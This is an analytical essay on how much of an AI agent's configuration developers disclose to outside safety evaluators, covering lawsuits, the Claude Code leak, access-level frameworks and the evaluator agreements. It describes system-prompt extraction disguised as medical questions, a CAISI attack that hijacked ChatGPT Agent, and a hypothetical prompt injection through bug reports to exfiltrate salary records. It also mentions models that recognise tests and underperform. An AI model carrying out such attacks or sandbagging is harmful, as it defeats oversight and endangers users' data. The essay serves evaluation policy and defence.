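OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Mullie opened an account using a Florida medical professional's identification number. In November 2024, he allegedly sent the chatbot dozens of messages, some disguised as medical questions, designed to make it reveal its system prompt. OpenEvidence called the prompt one of its "crown jewels" and sued for trade-secret theft, computer fraud, breach of contract and other violations.

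OpenEvidence said it had taken reasonable measures to protect the prompt by letting only a handful of employees see it, having staff sign confidentiality agreements, and training the model to resist extraction. The alleged use of a false identity also helped its case, because misrepresentation is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret under US law. It would have been harder to accuse a doctor who asked the same questions from an honest account.

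OpenEvidence's case was weak on what Pathway had obtained. OpenEvidence admitted that the full extent was unclear and alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had the prompt in whole or in part. According to the complaint, Pathway had defended the messages before the suit as "benign" and sent in good faith, and had compared them to benchmarking, the common practice of testing a competitor's product. OpenEvidence replied that benchmarking examines a product's answers, not its hidden instructions. In June 2025 Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it an attempt to thwart competition based solely on speculation, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al*.

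The court never ruled on whether the prompt was a trade secret. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway, and in October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case while keeping the right to refile. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity suit instead. OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret claims there too. Bloomberg Law reported that a judge let its claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment go ahead, along with Doximity's counterclaims. On October 15, 2026, the three companies told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, according to *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (Manganis, 2026).

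Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that lawyers doubted from the start that trade-secret law suited the dispute. OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret claims, which fits that view, though the company may have had other reasons. The surviving contract claim is the more useful precedent for a developer worried about evaluators, because an evaluator's contract can forbid disclosure of a prompt whether or not the prompt is a trade secret.

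### The exposure of Claude Code

On March 31, 2026, a security researcher named Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had accidentally made the source code of Claude Code public. Anthropic normally ships this scaffold to customers in a compressed form that is hard to read. But version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a debugging file that let anyone reconstruct the roughly 512,000 lines of original code, according to TechSpot (2026).

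SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the exposed code included Claude Code's agent architecture, tool integrations and execution logic, and pointed to possible future features called Kairos and autoDream. By the time Anthropic removed the package, people had made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. In a statement quoted by InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), Anthropic said that the cause was human error in packaging the release, "not a security breach", and that the release exposed no customer data or credentials.

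VentureBeat (2026) called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property" for a company with a reported $19 billion in annualised revenue. It made that judgement on the day of the leak, before any rival had time to sell a product based on the code. The number of copies indicates how widely the code spread but doesn't measure how much business Anthropic lost.

Several things suggest the commercial damage was limited. The file didn't contain Claude's weights, so anyone running a copy still needed a model, and those who chose Claude would normally have to pay for it. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, its competing scaffold, which suggests it doesn't consider secrecy essential to selling a coding agent. METR's tests also showed no clear advantage for Claude Code over a simple loop. However, much of Claude Code's value may lie in how well it works with a programmer, which METR didn't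 test, and the leaked code could save a competitor a lot of work on that.

The unreleased features may have been the more valuable part of the leak. If a rival could adapt Anthropic's version of a feature in three months instead of taking nine to think of and build its own, Anthropic would lose six months of its lead. One sign of this harm would be competitors releasing close copies of features that had appeared only in the leaked code, though some might already have been working on the same ideas.

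The leak may also have weakened Anthropic's legal position. US law can treat using a trade secret as misappropriation when the user knows it was disclosed by accident, but only if the information still qualifies as a secret. With tens of thousands of copies online, a defendant could argue that the code had become generally known. They could also question Anthropic's precautions, because a similar exposure occurred in 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026). The law requires only reasonable precautions, so a second mistake wouldn't necessarily show that Anthropic's were inadequate.

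Anthropic exposed the code through its own release process, with no evaluator involved. A developer that refused to show its scaffold to outsiders would still face that risk.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. But in October 2026, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that both companies feared these embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals.

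Trade-secret law gives a developer limited help once a rival has its configuration. xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that OpenAI had obtained xAI's secrets through former employees. A judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026 because xAI hadn't adequately alleged a connection between OpenAI and what the employees had supposedly taken, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. A developer might have the same difficulty suing a rival over information from an evaluator. The developer could sue the evaluator for breach of contract, but a small nonprofit probably couldn't pay for the loss.

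The measures under discussion were therefore mostly preventive. They included having the developer's employees observe embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would be more restrictive if it covered whole organisations rather than individuals. If it covered only individuals, METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff according to CNBC (2026), might manage to send different people to each company. If it covered all of METR, no one there could compare two developers' practices from the inside during the same period.

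The two companies had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters. Its sources said the companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as October 5, although talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved past that demand by October 8. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

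Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

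OpenAI's approach gives evaluators more freedom than a right of approval would, if OpenAI redacts narrowly. Readers can't easily check this, because a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. One of Reuters' sources said this overlap can lead to arguments. For example, an evaluator might find that a coding agent's monitor never reads the files the agent opens. The developer could call this a confidential detail of its scaffold, but customers would want to know before letting the agent open files from strangers. A note that the report contains redactions wouldn't tell them what had been removed.

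A developer can influence a report without a formal veto, as happened when METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the two groups changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

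### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary largely sympathetic to the researchers, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

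Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied ever sharing any. Wang warned that other employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

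The public accounts don't settle who is right, because neither side has said exactly what information was at issue. They also don't show that a system prompt or scaffold reached anyone who shouldn't have had it. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hadn't happened by November, when OpenAI named METR among its first embedded assessors.

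The dismissals could still affect what evaluators learn. If an engineer is unsure whether explaining the scaffold's memory system to METR is part of the job or a leak, they have good reason to say nothing. CNBC quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak. A developer could reduce that fear by stating in writing what its staff may tell each evaluator.

### How strong the claim is for each part

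Developers have better reasons to keep some parts of a configuration secret than others. The ratings below are rough judgements of commercial value, not of the risk of attack.

| Part | What a competitor would gain | Other ways to get it | Claim to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rules | Little | Users can often extract them | Weak |
| Task instructions and examples | Savings in testing | Users can often extract the general meaning | Moderate |
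| Tool descriptions | Savings in testing | Extraction works on some agents but not others | Moderate |
| Permissions | Little | Few | Weak |
| Inference-time settings | Little | Public documentation covers many of them | Weak |
| Scaffold code | Possibly months of engineering | Few, unless the developer publishes it | Strong if unpublished |
| Unreleased features | Advance notice of the developer's plans | Few | Strong until release |

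A list of what an agent can reach may help an attacker, so the weak rating for permissions doesn't mean a developer should publish them. But a developer that withholds the list from an evaluator for commercial reasons should be able to explain what a competitor would do with it.

Even a strong trade-secret claim is mainly a reason to keep information from competitors and the public. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement can examine a scaffold without ending its legal protection, so the developer's remaining concern is whether the evaluator will keep the agreement. That concern is more serious if the evaluator also advises a competitor, or if it receives a working copy of the code rather than a description of how the scaffold compacts its record. The developer can often withhold unreleased features, because an evaluator testing the current product rarely needs to see them.

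## Levels of disclosure, legal duties and current practice

A confidentiality agreement can protect a secret scaffold, but it doesn't determine how much of the configuration the developer should show. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale for this. They wanted evaluators, developers and policymakers to have common terms, partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

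### The scale for configurations

The scale has three steps. A developer chooses one according to how it weighs accurate results against the chance of a leak.

| Disclosure | What the evaluator receives | What the developer puts first |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | System prompt and affordances | Limiting what could leak |
| Substantial | Also context protocols and inference-time settings | Accuracy and security about equally |
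| Comprehensive | Also the scaffold's architecture and the steps that filter outside knowledge | Accuracy, or the developer can control the risk of a leak |

With minimal disclosure, an evaluator of the payroll agent would read its instructions and learn that it can open salary records and send emails. Substantial disclosure would also cover how the agent connects to the company's servers and databases, and settings such as its temperature. Comprehensive disclosure would further explain how the scaffold builds prompts, runs the action loop, and screens bug reports from strangers before the model reads them.

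The steps overlap in places. Charnock and colleagues define affordances as permissions, tools and scaffolds, so scaffolds appear at both the bottom and the top of the scale. They presumably mean that the evaluator first learns what the scaffold lets the model do and later learns how it works. But a developer could claim to meet the minimal step by saying that its agent "has memory and can use subagents", which wouldn't help an evaluator predict where the agent might lose a password. Tools are also split, with the tools themselves at the first step and their non-public settings at the second. A contract should therefore list the items the evaluator will receive, not just name a step.

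### AL1, AL2 and AL3

Configurations are one of four kinds of information in the framework. The others are training data, the developer's own test results and safety mitigations. Charnock and colleagues combine all four with model access and time to make three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning, filters on or off | Also fine-tuning, sampling controls, token probabilities, filter responses | Also activations, gradients, direct access to filters |
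| Configuration | System prompt, affordances | Also context protocols, inference-time settings | Also scaffold architecture, filtering of outside knowledge |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor update or low-risk model | Large jump in capability | Large jump where the release decision depends on the results |

Developers can choose different levels for access and information. For example, one worried about its trade secrets could offer deeper access to the model and less information about it. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access can't fully replace another. They also point out that evaluators on a short schedule may not have time to use extra information, but better information can partly make up for a short schedule. Which of these applies probably depends on the document, since an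 evaluator can read a system prompt in an hour but might need weeks to read a scaffold's code.

AL1 is called "minimal information" but includes the architecture of the filters and monitors, which the same paper elsewhere classes as substantial disclosure. An AL1 evaluator could therefore know how an output filter works without knowing the product's sampling settings, even though developers publish many of those settings. The paper also describes AL1 evaluators as having too little time to design their own tests, but gives them at least 20 business days, which it elsewhere treats as enough.

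### Problems with the order

The scale puts the scaffold last because a leak could expose valuable engineering and help attackers. If the scale ranked items by their effect on results, the scaffold would often come much earlier. GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench scored far higher with one scaffold than with another. Charnock and colleagues themselves justify disclosing the architecture by noting that scaffolding can greatly change performance even when the model stays the same.

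It would be better to describe the scaffold at AL1 and keep its code for AL3 than to move all scaffold information to AL1. Developers have a stronger case for keeping scaffold code secret than any other part of a configuration, and on some programming tasks the choice of scaffold made little difference. A page or two could explain what the scaffold keeps during compaction, when it retries a failed step and what makes it stop. An evaluator could use that to spot a likely cause of failure. Where the code is already public, as with Codex, developers have no reason to withhold it until AL3.

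The middle step also includes information with very different risks. An attacker would learn little from the reasoning effort and temperature settings, but could use a list of an agent's data sources to choose where to plant a prompt injection. A developer that objected to sharing the list might refuse the whole step and withhold the harmless settings too.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use information about how a system filters outside knowledge to test whether attackers can exploit its document retrieval. That may be the most important test for an agent that reads emails from strangers, yet an evaluator wouldn't receive the information until AL3. The developer should decide whether to share this information based on the purpose of the test rather than the general level of access.

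At the other end of the scale, Hurel and colleagues place system prompts at AL2 instead of AL1. Their framework starts from security risks, and they rate several risks of access to configurations as medium. Charnock and colleagues draw on the EU code, which lists the system prompt among the things evaluators may need. AL1 seems right for a chatbot whose users can already extract the prompt. The case for AL2 is stronger when the prompt belongs to an agent with long tool descriptions that are hard to extract. Until the two frameworks agree, a developer's promise of "AL1 access" may or may not include its system prompt.

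### How much evidence supports the levels

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on public information about the access evaluators receive, and they caution that actual practice may differ. Their descriptions of AL1 as current best practice and AL2 as the state of the art may therefore be inaccurate. For example, a developer could already be sharing its context protocols under a confidential contract.

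They also judge that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, since it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any remaining risks. The precedents they cite mostly concern other kinds of access. Developers have let outsiders fine-tune models, change sampling settings and see token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the UK's AISI and the US government's CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, with details of the safeguards' architecture and known vulnerabilities. None of these examples involves disclosing how a company's agent connects to its tools and data, so for configurations the judgement rests on an assessment of risk rather than on past disclosures.

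That judgement is still reasonable for inference-time settings, many of which are public. For data connections, it depends more on how well the evaluator protects the information. The classifier precedent supports disclosing these connections, because both companies were willing to share details of a safeguard's weaknesses with government evaluators, and those details are at least as useful to an attacker as a list of servers.

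### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most detailed official statement of what evaluators should receive. According to Charnock and colleagues, the relevant duties are spread over three appendices.

Under Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, companies that have signed the code have to reduce the risk that a test understates a model's capabilities, including because the model deliberately underperforms. Appendix 3.3 requires an assessment of whether safety mitigations work as planned and whether someone could get around them, including under attack. Appendix 3.4, on resources, lists the model specification, the system prompt, training data, test sets and past evaluation results as information for evaluation teams. It treats at least 20 business days for evaluation as appropriate for most risks and methods.

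According to Charnock and colleagues, the system prompt is the only part of a deployment configuration that the code names in that list. They argue that evaluators may need other configuration details to test mitigations properly under Appendix 3.3. A similar argument applies to elicitation. If an agent fails a long task because its scaffold discards old reasoning, an evaluator who doesn't know this could easily understate what the model can do. But a developer could reply that the evaluator can use its own scaffold, and the code doesn't clearly rule that out.

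Even for the system prompt, the duty to disclose depends on what is appropriate for the risk and the evaluation method. Suppose an evaluator asks for a coding assistant's system prompt. The case for disclosure is strong if the test measures whether the product's safeguards stop cyberattacks, because the prompt is one of those safeguards. But the developer has a plausible reason to refuse if the test measures the underlying model's knowledge of pathogens and runs without a system prompt.

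The code offers three standards for what is appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though this is their own interpretation. They note that meeting the best-practice or state-of-the-art standard may not be enough to comply with the code, and that people may reasonably disagree about which level a situation requires.

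The 20-day figure is easier to check against practice. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had four business days with Astra. These cases are not necessarily breaches, because the figure applies to most evaluations, not all, but they suggest that time is an obstacle even to AL1. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. Longer tests also risk producing results for a version that is never released, since the developer may change the model during those four weeks.

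The code applies only to companies that have signed it. The EU's AI Act binds anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, and it adds duties, including adversarial testing, for models that pose systemic risk. Signing the code is one way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model, for which it may get access to source code.

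These powers belong to the Commission, so an evaluator who is refused a system prompt can't fine the developer or order it to hand the prompt over. The threat of enforcement may still help the evaluator, because a developer that withheld the prompt might later have to explain to the Commission why its evaluation was adequate.

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 (Stosz et al., 2025) sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. Its central requirement, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". AEF-1 recommends that evaluators receive system prompts, information about training, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, as well as fine-tuning access if the model's users can fine-tune it.

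This requirement depends on what the evaluator is testing, so it avoids some problems with the order of the three levels. For example, an evaluator studying whether a coding agent forgets safety instructions during compaction needs to know how compaction works, and under AEF-1 that need is a reason to disclose it. Charnock's scale puts the same information in AL3, along with access to the model's activations, which the evaluator doesn't need for this test.

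However, "sufficient" is nearly as open to argument as "appropriate". AEF-1 may be more useful for now as a reporting format. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group will use it to document the conditions of its work. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare what each received without relying on general terms like "deep access".

### What evaluators have received so far

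Published accounts describe evaluators' access to models in more detail than their access to configurations. For METR's risk report of February to March 2026, developers gave METR access to their best internal models, including raw reasoning, and shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public version. The information about internal use and monitoring is relevant to configurations, but the report's summary of the access doesn't mention system prompts, permissions or scaffold designs.

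METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example because OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex. On Charnock's scale, details of a scaffold count as comprehensive disclosure, but OpenAI revealed little because Codex's code is public. AISI, a government evaluator with early access to Anthropic's models, had less help with Claude Code. Its researchers had to reverse-engineer Claude Code before they could imitate it, which is much the same method an ordinary customer could use.

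The American institute, CAISI, tested the security of a whole product, ChatGPT Agent, in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped the institute's team understand the system's architecture before they attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities, through which an attacker could have, under certain conditions, taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

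CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to attackers. It later got past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A test of the model alone would have missed this, because the attack depended on how the model interacted with the software around it. OpenAI credits early access with helping the team understand the system, but doesn't say whether it also shared design documents. The case supports giving evaluators more time with the real configuration, but only indirectly supports giving them a description of it.

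Outside testing before release has usually focused on particular capabilities. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, among other areas, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Evaluators in such tests apply their own methods to early checkpoints, so they may have little need for a product's system prompt. They would need the prompt if they wanted to predict how the finished product will behave.

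Apollo's public requests have also focused on the model. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that evaluators need white-box access because a model that recognises a test could hide its true behaviour. That is a strong argument for access to a model's internals but a weaker one for access to configurations, since realistic coding scaffolds alone have done little to stop models from suspecting a test. An evaluator worried about hidden scheming may therefore have good reason to ask for activations before asking for the scaffold.

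### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16, 2026. Each has a separate task, and the access differs accordingly.

| Assessor | What it will study | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems |
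| Goodfire | Models' behaviour during training, using their internal activity | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | A few models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |

Apollo can also examine relevant code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. A scaffold design could be withheld on security or intellectual property grounds, so Apollo might struggle to get one even if it were relevant.

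METR has more freedom within its first assessment, where it can set its own priorities and run its own searches and experiments on the chosen training run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, was still being planned when OpenAI made its announcement.

Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December and covers at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about internal-only models, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

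None of these descriptions includes a promise to disclose a public product's system prompt, permission list or scaffold design. Evaluators may still see some configuration details. For example, a full record of a test run would normally show the system prompt the model received and the tools it called. But a training run's configuration can differ from the one customers use, so these records wouldn't necessarily reveal the product's settings.

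The agreements are therefore hard to place on Charnock's scale. Goodfire's work on model internals goes beyond AL2, which suggests that practice has changed since January, when Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators hadn't piloted white-box access on closed models. Yet the public terms don't guarantee any of the four access to the system prompt and affordances of a released product, which belong to AL1. This makes sense for studies of training, but it means readers can infer little from the word "embedded" about whether an evaluator has seen the deployment configuration.

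### Anthropic's arrangements

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the partnership between Accenture and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) says Faculty will evaluate models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. It says embedded evaluators have access "comparable to an employee's", so they can watch models in training, speak to staff and follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what they should see.

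The announcement doesn't list system prompts or scaffolds, although someone following deployment decisions would presumably need to know about both. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October Anthropic was describing its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access, so Faculty had probably not yet received everything the September announcement described.

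METR has the most extensive access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". CNA reported that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

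Scaffolds aren't on that list of exclusions, so METR may be able to read the code and internal prompts of Claude Code if Anthropic's risk teams can. The exclusion of customer data could be more of an obstacle, because companies that build products on Claude write their own system prompts and connect their own databases, and Anthropic might treat both as customer data. METR could then examine the configurations of Anthropic's own products but not those of the many products other companies have built on its models.

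Anthropic is developing its own three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations, those in the second receive more information, and those in the third have employee-like access. Publication rights also increase after the first tier. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

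These tiers don't correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. METR is in Anthropic's top tier but has no access to the model's architecture, while AL3 includes full access to activations and gradients. An evaluator in Anthropic's first tier could in principle receive a complete scaffold design if its narrow investigation concerned that scaffold.

### Whether OpenAI's access is employee-level

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Boise State Public Radio reported that many researchers think the November agreements fall short of this. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, it has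 to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI declines to attest.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the agreements as support for a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to independent assessments. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they satisfy the accord and hopes the pilot will lead to the stronger access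 Altman described.

The critics are right about the current terms. Transluce, one of the four assessors, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's best defence is that these are pilots, and Transluce plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Conversations and internal messages could be very useful to someone studying a configuration. When a bug in Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning, an engineer investigating complaints could have told an evaluator that the product wasn't behaving as designed. Design documents wouldn't have revealed the bug. An evaluator limited to documents and approved staff would be more likely to learn about such a problem after the company had found it.

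METR's access at Anthropic is closer to what Altman promised, but neither company's arrangement settles whether its evaluators are independent. On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

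Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, though it thinks funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments. Direct payment doesn't break the letter's rule unless the amount depends on the results. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and must approve the people Transluce sends.

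## Ways to share a configuration without leaking it

A developer that agrees to disclose part of a configuration can limit the damage from a leak by controlling what it hands over, who can open it and for how long. The evaluator also needs to keep its tests secret, because a developer that sees them in advance could prepare for them.

### One disclosure from request to deletion

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a stranger could plant instructions in a public bug report that make the payroll agent email salary records out of the company. Hurel and colleagues list security controls for outside access, arranged by the risk each one reduces. The table roughly matches some of them to the steps of sharing the agent's configuration with this evaluator.

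| Step | Control | Type | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the claim to test | Access limited to the evaluation's scope | Procedural | Both |
| Decide which parts it needs | Need-to-know approval | Procedural | Developer |
| Remove credentials and customer data | Least privilege, data-loss prevention tools | Technical | Developer |
| Grant named people access | Multifactor login, hardware security keys | Technical | Developer |
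| Log use | Session logging and review | Procedural | Both |
| Revoke access | Credentials that expire automatically | Technical | Developer |
| Delete copies | Data destruction requirements | Contractual | Both |
| Review the report | Responsible disclosure agreement | Contractual | Both |

The developer and the evaluator first write down the claim to be tested, in this case that a stranger can't get salary records out through the bug tracker. To test it, the evaluator needs the tool list, the permissions, the rules on which calls run without approval, and a description of what the input filter reads. It doesn't need the compaction code or the prompt's worked examples. Hurel and colleagues have the developer alone approve what the evaluator needs to know, which is awkward when the evaluator understands the test better. The evaluator should at least keep a record of what it asked for and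 didn't get.

An engineer replaces live access tokens with test ones and real salary records with invented ones. Deleting too much can mislead the evaluator. If the engineer removes the whole line about a database token, the evaluator won't learn that the agent can write to the database. A note such as "payroll database token, read and write, value removed" keeps the token secret but lets the evaluator see that the agent has write access.

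A developer can show the documents to two named people and log what they read. Either side might later dispute the log, and one remedy is a log that reveals any tampering. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) includes one in its design for a system that scores grant applications.

When the test ends, the logins expire and the evaluator deletes its copies. The developer can confirm that an account is closed, but it can't check whether someone kept a photograph of the screen, so it has to rely on the contract for that. The evaluator can keep a cryptographic hash of the file to show later which version it read. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It doesn't contain the text, but anyone who has the file can check that it matches.

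The developer alone is responsible for every technical control on Hurel's list, and both parties share responsibility for the contractual ones. The evaluator has sole responsibility for none of the controls, not even its own policy for storing transcripts. When responsibility is shared, each side may assume the other has acted, so the contract should name a person for each step.

### Protecting the evaluator's tests

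Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that proposals for secure access mostly protect developers and neglect evaluators. They define the problem with four sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

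P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In the payroll case, the description of the filter falls into the first overlap. The second overlap arises because the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the tests.

Evaluators have good reasons to object to a developer seeing their test questions. The developer might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would then mean little. Some questions also contain hazardous information. Bucknall and colleagues compare a developer that tailors its system to a known test with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

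Most evaluators reach proprietary models through the developer's own interface, which could record every prompt. Some developers offer not to retain certain customers' data, but an evaluator may be unable to check that they comply. The makers of the ARC benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private one.

Asking for part of a configuration can also reveal what the evaluator plans to test. If an evaluator asks only whether the filter reads bug reports, the developer can probably guess what the evaluator will try and could fix that one route before the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators request only what they need, but a narrower request reveals more about the test. One solution is for the developer to supply a hash of each part of the configuration before the evaluator asks for anything. If the developer then changes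 the filter, the description it hands over will no longer match the hash. Another solution is for evaluators to request the same parts of the configuration every time.

Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers review patterns in evaluators' queries, but this could reveal the tests to the developers. Developers could instead log which documents each person opened, which would protect the configuration without recording the test prompts.

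Anthropic has given one reason to let developers see the tests. After an early audit by ARC, the group now called METR, it wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access or information. This is convincing for configurations, because an engineer can explain how a filter works without seeing the prompts that will test it.

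### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can establish | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the product without seeing its configuration | What the product does for that account on that date | The tests, and anything a customer could extract |
| Reading documents on a server whose access expires | Likely causes of a result, and what else to test | Notes, photographs, a stolen login |
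| Working on the developer's premises | Causes, by questioning engineers and running altered versions | What evaluators remember, and the tests |
| Running tests in protected hardware | That identified software produced the result | Whatever the results reveal, or a flaw exposes |

Testing the product is enough to disprove the payroll claim. If the evaluator plants 200 bug reports and the agent sends out salary records in 24 of the trials, the claim is false regardless of what is in the documents. If the agent sends none in 200 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence). That limit applies only to the kind of attack the evaluator tried.

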